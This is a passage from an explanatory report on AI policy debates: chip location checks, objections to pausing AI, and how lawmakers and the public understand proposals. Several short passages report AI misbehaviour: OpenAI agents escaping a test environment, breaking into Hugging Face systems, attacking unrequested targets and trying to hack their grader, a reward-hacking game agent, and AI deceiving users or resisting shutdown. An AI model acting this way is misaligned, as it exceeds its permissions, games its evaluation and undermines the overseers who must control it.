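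Reber's security argument also partly applies to location checks alone. A check needs a secret key, software that answers outside requests, and usually a way to update that software. An attacker could target any of these, and a flaw in a compulsory system could affect data centres around the world. Foreign customers may also suspect that the American government will want more than their chips' location. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia only days before Reber's post to ask about alleged backdoors, so the company had a commercial reason to deny them as firmly as possible.

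The severity of the risk depends on the design. Many advanced chips already hold secret keys and receive software updates, so a check that uses them might add little new danger. In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software that could help customers locate their chips, and insisted that the software contained no kill switch. This makes it hard to argue that a location check must include a kill switch. It doesn't settle whether the government should make checks compulsory, because customers can decline or remove optional software and smugglers certainly would.

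If Cotton's bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

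## What objections do people raise to slowing or stopping AI, and which rest on a mistake?

Anyone can check a claim about SB 1047 against the text of the bill, but many calls to slow or stop AI come as open letters and essays, and it is often unclear what their critics are objecting to. People use "pause", "slow down", "pace" and "ban superintelligence" for different requests, and a valid objection to one may not apply to another.

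### Requests that sound alike

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Under the pause, companies could have kept selling their existing models, and most AI research would have continued. In 2025, the institute gathered over 50,000 signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence, the AI Safety Newsletter reported. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and the public strongly supported building it.

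Even people who signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause meant different things by it. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined why early signatories had signed. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 people, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Hardly any had signed with much hope of a pause, and several doubted that it was the right step. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. The signatories mostly wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and one hoped the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious.

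The signatories also wanted different things to happen next. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought nobody should develop systems more powerful than GPT-4 if there was even a 1% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop work, but wanted somebody to be able to examine how they trained their models. A journalist counting signatures would list both men as supporters of a pause. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and the people who replied may have had more doubts than those who didn't. Still, it is good evidence that signing a letter doesn't imply agreeing with it.

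Employees of AI companies made a more modest request in July 2026, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A reader could easily have missed this, because SmarterX headlined its summary *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*.

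These signatories disagreed among themselves too. Dean Ball, who joined OpenAI after working on the SB 1047 poll, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. His colleague Leo Gao thought that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", and Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban. Most signatories gave no public explanation. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on launch day, contains comments from only 70 of the 1,134 signatories.

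Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked companies to slow down. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees to confirm that they had. He hoped that companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

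Elon Musk endorsed Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown but expected research to continue at the same speed, and suggested companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Delaying releases is a much smaller request than slowing research. The blogger Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes other readers who thought Amodei was promoting Anthropic before its share sale, or that he had asked for far too little.

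In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also announced that Anthropic would postpone pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, for its next flagship by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued. Anthropic paused one training run while its chief executive opposed pausing the whole field, so a headline about a "pause" could mislead people about either the company's decision or his position.

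### Why people disagreed with the extinction statement

The most detailed evidence on ordinary people's objections concerns a different text, a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. It described reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside other risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". In Rethink Priorities' first survey about the statement, 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed.

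To find out why people disagreed with the CAIS statement on AI, Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 new respondents through Prolific and asked them to explain their answers. Its report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, covers the 342 who disagreed. One researcher sorted their comments by theme and another checked the results.

| Theme of the comment | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
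| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of harm, for example because it isn't conscious | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

A comment could fit several themes, so the shares add up to more than 100%. They are shares of only the people who disagreed, so 5% is about 17 people, or less than 2% of everyone surveyed. Rethink Priorities did not weight the sample to match the population.

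These people were disagreeing with a statement about priorities and had not seen a policy. Many objected to the comparison with nuclear war, which they seem to have read as a claim that the dangers were equal. They might still have supported audits. One person disagreed because they thought regulation would keep AI from becoming a danger. That reason almost supports an AI safety measure. Another said they didn't understand why nobody could just shut off the computer running a dangerous AI, and might well have welcomed a shutdown requirement.

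Rethink Priorities thinks many of the comments about control rest on factual mistakes, such as the belief that AI can only do what people program it to do. But it warns that people may not know their real reasons, and that someone who gives up one objection may move on to another. The 23.4% who rejected the idea of extinction were making a forecast. Many experts in Field's survey also thought such risks were overstated, so these respondents can't all be dismissed as uninformed.

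An objection to slowing or stopping AI can rest on a false belief about the proposal, a disputed forecast or a difference of values. The same sentence can express any of these, depending on who says it and which proposal they mean.

### "China will not stop"

In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If Johnson was responding to Amodei, he was objecting to something Amodei had not proposed. Amodei wanted to keep China behind by restricting its access to chips and chipmaking equipment and by protecting models from theft (*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express).

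The employees who signed the July statement also recognized this problem. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked for an international effort. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do.

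Critics who doubt that China would slow its AI research may be right. Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum in December that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao accepted rules to make AI trustworthy, but not limits that would hold the technology back. The experts quoted in Global Times saw the American debate as an attempt to contain China.

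It is less clear that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. One way they follow it is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. If following American companies saves them about six months, and American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer for something to copy, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects limits on American computing power to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

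These estimates weaken the objection to a modest slowdown. They weaken the objection to a long American halt much less, because Chinese companies could eventually close even a 14-month gap without American companies to follow. Measuring the gap after American companies had delayed several releases would provide better evidence, as would an agreement with China that inspectors could check. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, but it doesn't commit either to slow down.

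Some people would object to slowing or stopping AI even if the American lead were secure, because they fear Chinese dominance more than an accident and would accept almost no added risk of Chinese dominance. Many voters weigh these risks differently. In a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, 50% wanted to use the American lead to impose safety limits on every country, and 23% wanted to race for a decisive advantage.

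### "We would lose all useful AI"

People who expect a pause to take away their AI tools are usually mistaken about the proposal. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have left GPT-4 on sale. The Sanders–Casar bill would also leave existing products on the market, though its limits on fine-tuning would gradually make some of them outdated.

The objection is much stronger when it concerns AI that doesn't exist yet. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, even a one-year delay would lead to many preventable deaths. He replies that progress would still seem fast, and that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. People can accept both of his forecasts and still disagree about how many delayed cures a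 smaller risk of catastrophe is worth.

It would help to know how many medical advances depend on the next frontier model and how many could come from better use of current ones. Some people also worry that a temporary halt would become permanent. One OpenAI employee who signed the July statement promised to fight "endless unachievable gates to proceed". The worry about permanence is reasonable when a proposal doesn't specify what would end the pause.

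### "Nobody could enforce it"

Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* answers the objection that, even if a pause were feasible in principle, the United States and China would not keep to it for long because each fears falling behind. The July signatories agreed that the world lacks the necessary tools, and asked the government to help build them. Rejecting their request because the tools are missing would be a mistake, but the lack of tools is a serious objection to starting a worldwide pause tomorrow.

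Enforcement would depend on detecting secret training of forbidden models. Amodei's evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors who work inside some banks, could examine a company's training process as well as its finished models, but only if the company let them in. He concedes that it would be hard to verify what authoritarian governments were doing, and that some forms of cooperation between American companies are legally difficult without government support.

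Checks at release would be easier, but they would miss models that companies use only internally. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, as Nolan reports.

Researchers could test part of this objection by asking a company to hide a training run and seeing whether inspectors find it. If inspectors repeatedly missed such runs, supporters of an international pause should be less confident. Finding them would be weaker evidence, since a government determined to cheat would probably hide its work better than a volunteer.

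### "Government is not competent"

Some supporters of a pause also doubt that governments would handle AI well. John Edwards, who signed the 2023 letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that governments generally don't understand technology. Phillip Isola, a computer scientist who also signed, expected the American government to "probably mess it up" but thought that was better than ignoring AI.

Since then, critics have gained a better argument than that officials are ignorant. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration restricted some frontier models and allowed the release of others, with few rules and little transparency, according to Nolan. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Someone who followed these events might reasonably expect officials with the power to slow AI to use it arbitrarily, or to help companies they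 liked.

Officials need not do all the judging. Amodei suggested that evaluators could come from independent organisations such as METR, which tests AI models. But according to UA.News, the law he outlined in November would also let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous, so people who object to giving the government that power have not misunderstood him. Some of them would object even if officials used the power well, because they want the state to have less power over companies.

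For everyone else, the best evidence would be a record of how often government testing found a danger the developer had missed and how often it delayed a harmless model. It would also be fair to ask for a similar record from the companies, which Johnson thinks can regulate themselves.

### "AI is not conscious, so it cannot be dangerous"

A few people in Rethink Priorities' sample thought that AI could not be a threat because it has no consciousness or emotions. They misunderstood what AI safety measures assume. Struckman and Kupiec note that the Future of Life Institute, for example, attributes the risk to AI's competence and explicitly not to malevolence or consciousness. Whether an AI could be conscious is an open question in philosophy, but testing whether an AI helps with bioweapons is just as useful either way.

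A more careful critic might argue that people seek power because evolution gave them drives, and that a machine without drives has no reason to do the same. The usual reply is that developers train AI systems to achieve goals, and a system can pursue a goal harmfully without feeling anything. Struckman and Kupiec give the example of a program told to maximise its score in a racing game, which goes in circles collecting coins instead of finishing the course. In the more serious Hugging Face incident, according to Amodei, OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to and tried to hack the system grading them.

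People still disagree about whether such behaviour could lead to a catastrophe. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If nothing like that happens by September 2027, that won't prove AI lacked the ability. But critics would have a good case if incidents became rarer and milder as models grew more capable, and that case wouldn't depend on whether AI is conscious.

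### "Other problems matter more"

The most common objection in Rethink Priorities' study was that other problems, especially climate change, are higher priorities. This objection is the least likely to rest on a mistake, because someone who wants politicians to spend their limited time on a problem that is already killing people has a different view of what matters most. Among respondents younger than the median age, 43.3% mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of older ones, although the researchers had not planned this comparison and recommend repeating it with a larger sample.

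Other people were predicting when AI would become a threat. Of the 342, 7.9% combined this objection with the claim that AI was not a threat yet. Rethink Priorities noticed that many people treated AI's current limits as enough reason not to worry, without explaining why there would be time to act later. Some of their evidence is now out of date. In 2023, one person pointed out that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not reliably take down a text message. The July signatories thought that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which there could be very little time to prepare. Evidence on how fast that is happening should matter to people who object because of timing, but not to those who would put the climate first regardless.

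People who consider climate change a more urgent problem than AI can still support a slowdown. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics who signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, thought it absurd to develop ever more complex AI during a climate emergency. An audit that developers pay for would take little money from climate policy. Asking people to rank problems doesn't measure what they think of such an audit.

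### What supporters get wrong

A parent might support a pause because she wants chatbots out of her children's school, but none of the requests described above would remove existing products. Many of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed worried about problems that existing models could cause, such as misinformation and fraud. Vardi thought it was already too late to keep criminals from using AI to write phishing emails, and a pause on training larger models would not have changed that.

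Supporters can make the same mistake about jobs. CBS News found that concern about job losses was especially strong among people who thought the government should restrict the use of AI. Some may expect restrictions to protect their jobs, while others may distrust the technology. Anyone who thinks a pause would end job losses is mistaken, because employers could keep automating work with the models they already have. Struckman and Kupiec concluded in 2023 that the systems existing then would inevitably displace jobs. A pause could still prevent further losses from more capable models, but that is a forecast. Asking supporters what they expect employers to do during a pause would help show which of them are mistaken and which are making that forecast.

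Another mistake is to assume that time alone makes AI safer. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thinks researchers could use an extra year or two well. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a critic of the July statement whose comments thezvi reprints, thinks human security measures would be futile against AI that had begun to improve itself in earnest. Someone who agrees with Soares has little reason to want a short pause unless it leads to a much longer one.

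Campaigners also read too much into signatures if they cite the 2023 letter as proof that its signatories expected AI to destroy humanity. A large majority of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec heard from did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes the letter warned about.

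## How do lawmakers and their staff come to understand a proposal?

Lawmakers have more reason than most people to read a bill, since they may have to vote on it. But they face far more bills than they can read, so they often rely on accounts from assistants, lobbyists, campaigners, witnesses at hearings or colleagues.

### Small offices, many subjects

Members of the British House of Commons typically have three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures usually have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none, according to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). García Martínez briefs parliamentarians for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. She rarely found an office with anyone free to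 research AI, and most of the staff she spoke to knew little or nothing about it.

Congressional offices are larger, but they can also be unaware of gaps in existing law. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, a later account by García Martínez, quotes an American advocate who writes as Mass_Driver. In December 2024, the advocate met at least five congressional offices that were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. An aide who thinks those laws already protect whistleblowers at AI companies would see the whistleblower clause in Anthropic's draft bill as redundant, even if the aide could describe the clause correctly.

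Lobbyists offer busy offices a ready-made explanation of a proposal. Mass_Driver counted 299 federal lobbyists employed by Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, though many must have worked on taxes, privacy or competition instead of AI. In an Effective Altruism Forum post, lgonza and a co-author used official disclosures to count 314 AI-related meetings with ministers at Britain's technology department between October 2024 and December 2025. Industry representatives outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Ordinary members of Parliament do not have to disclose their meetings, so the balance in their offices may differ.

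Companies often know best how a bill would affect their work, so their account of it may well be accurate. But a lawmaker's office with no time to check can't easily tell an accurate warning from a false one, such as the claim that SB 1047 would jail developers for honest mistakes.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, mostly with a colleague. She met parliamentarians in 126 of them and only staff in the other 14. Members of the Commons made up 42% of the sample, members of the Lords 35% and members of the devolved legislatures 22%.

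Briefings lasted about 45 minutes. García Martínez showed the names of the scientists and company heads who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, explained how developers train AI, and brought polls and news articles. She then asked each parliamentarian to support a campaign statement, which warned that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and called for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

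García Martínez estimated, based on the first 70 or so briefings (up to May 2025), that 80–85% of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for simple tasks such as drafting a speech. This was her impression from conversations rather than a test result. It concerns familiarity with AI in general, not with any particular measure.

Some lawmakers assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme, that is, to pursue a goal while hiding this from its developers. People make much the same mistake when they think AI must be conscious to be dangerous. A lawmaker who makes it could confuse a test for deceptive behaviour with an inquiry into whether machines have minds, and see no point in requiring the test.

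Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that AI systems can deceive users or resist shutdown without any engineer programming them to. They seem to have pictured AI as ordinary software, which makes outside testing look unnecessary.

One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any project that posed unacceptable risks, adding, "That is what boards are for!" Someone who believes this will think that audits and government reviews add little. García Martínez suggests asking such a person whether boards always prevent harm. That question is too easy to answer, because a lawmaker can admit that boards sometimes fail and still expect them to stop something this dangerous. The parliamentarian was predicting how companies behave, and the best evidence would be what boards have done when they knew of a serious danger.

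Other doubts had little to do with how AI works. Some lawmakers pointed out that governments had not even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet, and asked how they could manage something as powerful as AI. One staff member thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and that even the recipes weren't very good. That person may have understood exactly what a testing law would require but thought AI wasn't capable enough to need testing.

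About one in three of the lawmakers in the early briefings agreed to support the campaign. By May 2026 it had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster, and lgonza puts the success rate at about 48.5% among politicians who had not backed it before their meeting. Neither rate includes people who ignored or declined an invitation. Lawmakers who already worried about AI were probably more likely to accept, which would make the briefings look more persuasive than they were. It is harder to tell whether those who accepted knew more or less about AI than Parliament as a whole, since lawmakers who knew a lot may have seen no need for a basic briefing.

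The assessment by lgonza comes closest to an outside check on ControlAI's campaign, but it is not independent. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft, as they disclose. They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it had recruited parliamentarians unusually fast for its size. ControlAI won 125 supporters in 16 months, while Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won 246 in about five and a half years. But the campaigns asked for very different things, and a count of signatures doesn't measure what the signatories understood.

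García Martínez calls a public stance a "verifiable signal" that lawmakers understand the issue. As with the 2023 pause letter, a signature is better evidence that they are willing to be associated with the issue than that they understand it. ControlAI's supporters had usually heard a full explanation, but they also influenced each other through elite cues. Once the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters, recruiting became easier because existing supporters made introductions and members felt safer joining colleagues they trusted.

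The campaign statement also did not specify a measure. ControlAI has since used its meetings to argue for a prohibition on superintelligence. In March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. A lawmaker who wants "binding regulation" could consistently oppose both, so the 125 names do not measure support for either.

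### How informed officials feel

Surveys that did not recruit officials through a campaigner's invitation also found many of them unsure of their knowledge of AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and a separate sample of 504 a year later. A polling organisation selected both samples at random from American counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. Across both years, 52% (54% elsewhere in the paper) said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they would. Many officials had little reason to learn more, since 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to decide anything about AI in the next few years.

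Officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, one taken before ChatGPT launched and one after. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%. Yet Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in support for any specific policy. They may have missed smaller changes, because each official saw only five of the fifteen policies. Still, the results suggest that officials became more convinced that government should regulate AI, while their views on how to regulate it changed little.

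Officials also rated their own knowledge, and people can be confident but wrong, as in the Illinois welfare survey. An official who is wrongly confident probably won't ask for advice, though one who feels uninformed might. The results also may not apply to Congress or state legislatures, where members have more staff and are more likely to face a bill on frontier models.

There is less evidence on state legislators, and some of it is very thin. In March 2026, 40 members of Ohio's 132-seat General Assembly answered an anonymous six-question poll, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*. Most used AI in their work, and 38% were undecided on whether government should use it more. Among Democrats, 73% wanted the federal government to regulate AI and 7% preferred the states. Among Republicans, 28% preferred federal regulation, 40% preferred state regulation,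 and 8% wanted none.

These percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 7% would be one person. Nine of the 40 legislators were undecided about who should regulate AI. Axios reports "confusion and indecision", but the poll did not test knowledge, and people can be undecided because they understand the arguments on both sides.

State legislators can also consult the AI committees that 31 states have set up. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed the 18 committee reports published so far. They scored each report in nine areas, such as health and education, giving up to two points for how thoroughly it covered AI's benefits and up to two for how thoroughly it covered the risks. Overall, the reports covered benefits more thoroughly than risks. In government services, for example, they scored 30 out of a possible 36 points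 for benefits and 21 for risks.

None of the committees discussed the risk that AI might pursue goals in conflict with human ones, and only 13% of their reports, or two or three, mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. In the research literature that Migineishvili and colleagues used for comparison, 48% of documents covered the first risk and 57% covered the second group. The comparison is a little unfair, because those documents classify AI risks, while many of the committees were mainly interested in economic growth or in how their own state could use AI. But a legislator who relied on one of these reports would learn little about the dangers that bills on frontier models address, and might understand every duty in such a bill without knowing its purpose.

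### Industry testimony in the Senate

At hearings, lawmakers can question people who know more than they do, but those people often have a stake in the answers. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She identified three assumptions that industry witnesses expressed and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies are defending national values by building it.

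Senators' later remarks left out some of the witnesses' caveats. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told them that his company hoped to build tools that could one day help cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that its current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, included "curing cancer" in a list of AI's "enormously productive uses". He may have meant future uses, but a lawmaker who thinks AI can already cure cancer will overestimate what patients would lose if a testing rule delayed the next model.

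Blumenthal also said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly anyone to enforce the law. Leach takes this to mean that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider rules that would slow AI down or limit its developers' power. This reading is hard to accept, because in September 2023 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies that develop advanced models to get a licence from an independent body. He seems to have understood the idea of a pause but doubted that it was feasible. Still, a lawmaker who is sure a pause can't happen has little reason to find out which work it would stop.

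Other witnesses told senators what a good law would look like. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted "precision regulation" that governed particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, much as Newsom later argued in his veto of SB 1047. Altman asked that no new law stop smaller companies and open-source researchers from innovating. He also proposed licences for the most capable models, so he was in effect arguing for a threshold. A senator who remembered only his concern for small companies might assume that any AI bill would burden them, and not check whether a particular bill exempted them.

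Leach's study is useful for finding arguments that may have influenced senators, but it doesn't show that they did. She interpreted the transcripts alone and did not interview the senators, who could have held these beliefs before the witnesses spoke. She also counts the witnesses inconsistently, in one place describing industry representatives as ten of sixteen participants, although 21 people testified. Industry witnesses were not the only ones who expected enormous benefits. Stuart Russell, an academic who had signed the 2023 pause letter, estimated that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

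Calling these beliefs misunderstandings also assumes they are false. Leach thinks AI will never live up to the industry's promises, but both that view and the promises are forecasts. A senator who repeats a company's forecast as an established fact has made a mistake even if the forecast comes true.

### How AI bills became partisan

Before ChatGPT, state legislators in both parties wanted to regulate AI but disagreed on how. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a December 2021 survey of state legislators. Of the 7,355 invited, 129 from 44 states responded (about 2%), and Republicans were somewhat overrepresented. Of respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to softer oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans.

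The parties also differed on whom to consult. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, while Democrats were more inclined to consult the federal government and international bodies. Legislators voting on the same bill may therefore have heard quite different accounts of it. Both parties, however, ranked academics second on ethical and social questions and third on security and economic competition.

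Jacobson and colleagues examined how AI laws in three states won or lost support across party lines. They read committee testimony, floor debates and voting records.

| Law | What it required | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to the documents behind tools that assess defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent before an employer uses AI to review a video interview | Bipartisan |
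| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race and ethnicity from some employers that use AI in hiring | Some Republicans opposed it |
| Colorado, 2021 | Tests and reports by insurers that use AI in pricing | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition tools for police and public schools | Some Republicans supported it |

The researchers conclude that a bill becomes partisan when its supporters link AI to a subject on which the parties already disagree, such as racial justice. Supporters can instead place a bill in whichever policy area will cause the least conflict, a strategy the researchers call "subsystem shopping". In Idaho, the Republican sponsor first argued that tools for assessing defendants could be racially biased. Opponents disputed this, so he emphasised transparency instead, and the bill passed unanimously.

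However, legislators also removed the Idaho bill's requirement to show that the tools were free from bias, and this may have won more votes than the new argument did. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to show legislators the same text with different arguments for it.

Industry sometimes supported regulation. The head of the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail, helped draft the Idaho bill. Those companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail, which the tools made easier. Lawmakers heard an argument for transparency from a group that wanted to limit the tools. The argument could still be sound, but lawmakers needed to know who was making it and why.

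Legislators can agree on what a bill requires while expecting different things from it, as in Illinois. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that some Democrats saw the 2019 notice rule as a first step towards tougher rules, while some Republicans may have welcomed it as a light rule that implied approval of AI in hiring. The agreement weakened two years later when legislators proposed the reporting requirement, even though that requirement had no enforcement provisions. Bipartisan votes for a transparency law on frontier models may likewise be weak evidence that the same legislators would support mandatory audits.

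The two Colorado laws suggest that witnesses influence lawmakers, but the laws are too different to prove it. On insurance, lawmakers heard from ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and twelve civil rights, consumer or economic justice groups, but no academics. On facial recognition, six academics supported restrictions and only two witnesses opposed the bill. The academics may have won over some Republicans, but the facial recognition law mainly restricted public bodies rather than private companies, which could also explain their support.

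None of these laws concerned frontier models, and the researchers studied only bills that passed. They think the bipartisan period was already ending as AI companies organised their lobbying and lawmakers turned to stronger measures. Legislators are now more likely to know their party's position on an AI bill before they learn what is in it.

### What lawmakers think citizens want

Governments sometimes ask the public for comments, but the people who reply are rarely typical. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined three public consultations on AI. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Individuals sent about three-quarters of the American submissions but only 36% of the published Australian ones. In Colombia, more than half came from academics.

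The governments also did little to help people understand what they were commenting on. American officials asked nine main questions and 52 further ones about open models. Most people answered only a few, and some seemed confused. Colombia's science ministry gave people just over a week to comment and did not attach its draft plan to the invitation. It published the final version six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. An official reading such replies would not know which people had understood the proposal.

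Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments really changed policy because of the comments. This seems harsh on Australia, which published a detailed response and linked its new temporary expert advisory group to what people had asked for. The study covers government agencies, not legislatures, but lawmakers also hear mostly from people who choose to contact them. For example, ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails to politicians. A politician who received many of them could easily overestimate how many constituents worried about superintelligence.

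Research on other issues shows that politicians can be badly wrong about public opinion. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron compared 3,765 American politicians' beliefs about their constituents' views with estimates based on polls. Politicians in both parties, especially Republicans, overestimated support for conservative policies. The researchers suspected this was partly because Republican citizens were more likely to contact politicians.

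Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019) that senior congressional staff also often misjudged constituents' opinions. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for information made larger errors. Neither study covered AI, but if the same pattern holds there, offices that hear mainly from technology companies may underestimate support for regulating them.

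Campaigners can also lead lawmakers to overestimate public support for a proposal. García Martínez brought a YouGov poll, commissioned by ControlAI, in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. A lawmaker could mistake that for support for a particular bill, but people may react differently when they hear about penalties or a new agency, as with SB 1047.

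Lawmakers can also misjudge each other. When ControlAI first showed its campaign statement to several MPs and staff, they warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians later signed it. A lawmaker who privately supports a measure may keep quiet because they wrongly think their colleagues would find it absurd.

A researcher could test whether lawmakers misjudge support for an AI safety measure by asking them to predict how their constituents would answer a question about it, then asking the constituents the same question. The wording would have to be identical, because a guess that was almost right for one wording could be far too low for another.

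## Which methods reveal what people take a proposal to mean?

People who tell a pollster they oppose a shutdown requirement may be thinking of a button on the president's desk, a switch inside every laptop, or what the bill actually proposes. A researcher has to find out what each person has in mind without first explaining the requirement. This is difficult because almost any question about a measure reveals something about it.

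### The mental-models method

M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed the most thorough method, the mental models approach, in the 1990s to explain risks such as radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses. Organisations usually asked technical experts what to tell the public, then had their own staff approve a draft. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) complain in *Our Mental Models Approach* that if readers missed the point, the organisation might conclude that the public was stupid or hysterical.

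Their method has five steps. First, experts draw an influence diagram, with a box for everything that matters and an arrow from each box to whatever it affects. For *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance*, researchers drafted a diagram from official health websites, then revised it in discussions with experts. They traced causes to effects, and also listed all the relevant factors before working out how they were connected. For an AI safety measure, researchers would naturally start with the text of the bill.

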